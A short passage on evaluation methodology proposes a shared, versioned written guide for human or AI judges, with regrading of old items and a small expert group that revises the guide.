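One compromise is to put what judges learn into a written guide. When someone discovers a new kind of fault, the developer adds it to the guide, and every later judge starts with the same version. The judge's standard is then part of the query, and the developer can see it, date it and undo changes to it. With an AI judge, the developer can also regrade all the old items using the new version, so that early grades follow the same rules as later ones. Doing this with people would cost as much as the original grading, but the developer could regrade a sample to estimate how many verdicts would change.

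A mistake in a guide affects every judge at once, and much of what an expert knows is hard to write down. A developer could therefore have a small group of experienced judges look for new faults and revise the guide, while people or models who come to each case fresh give the verdicts used in training.
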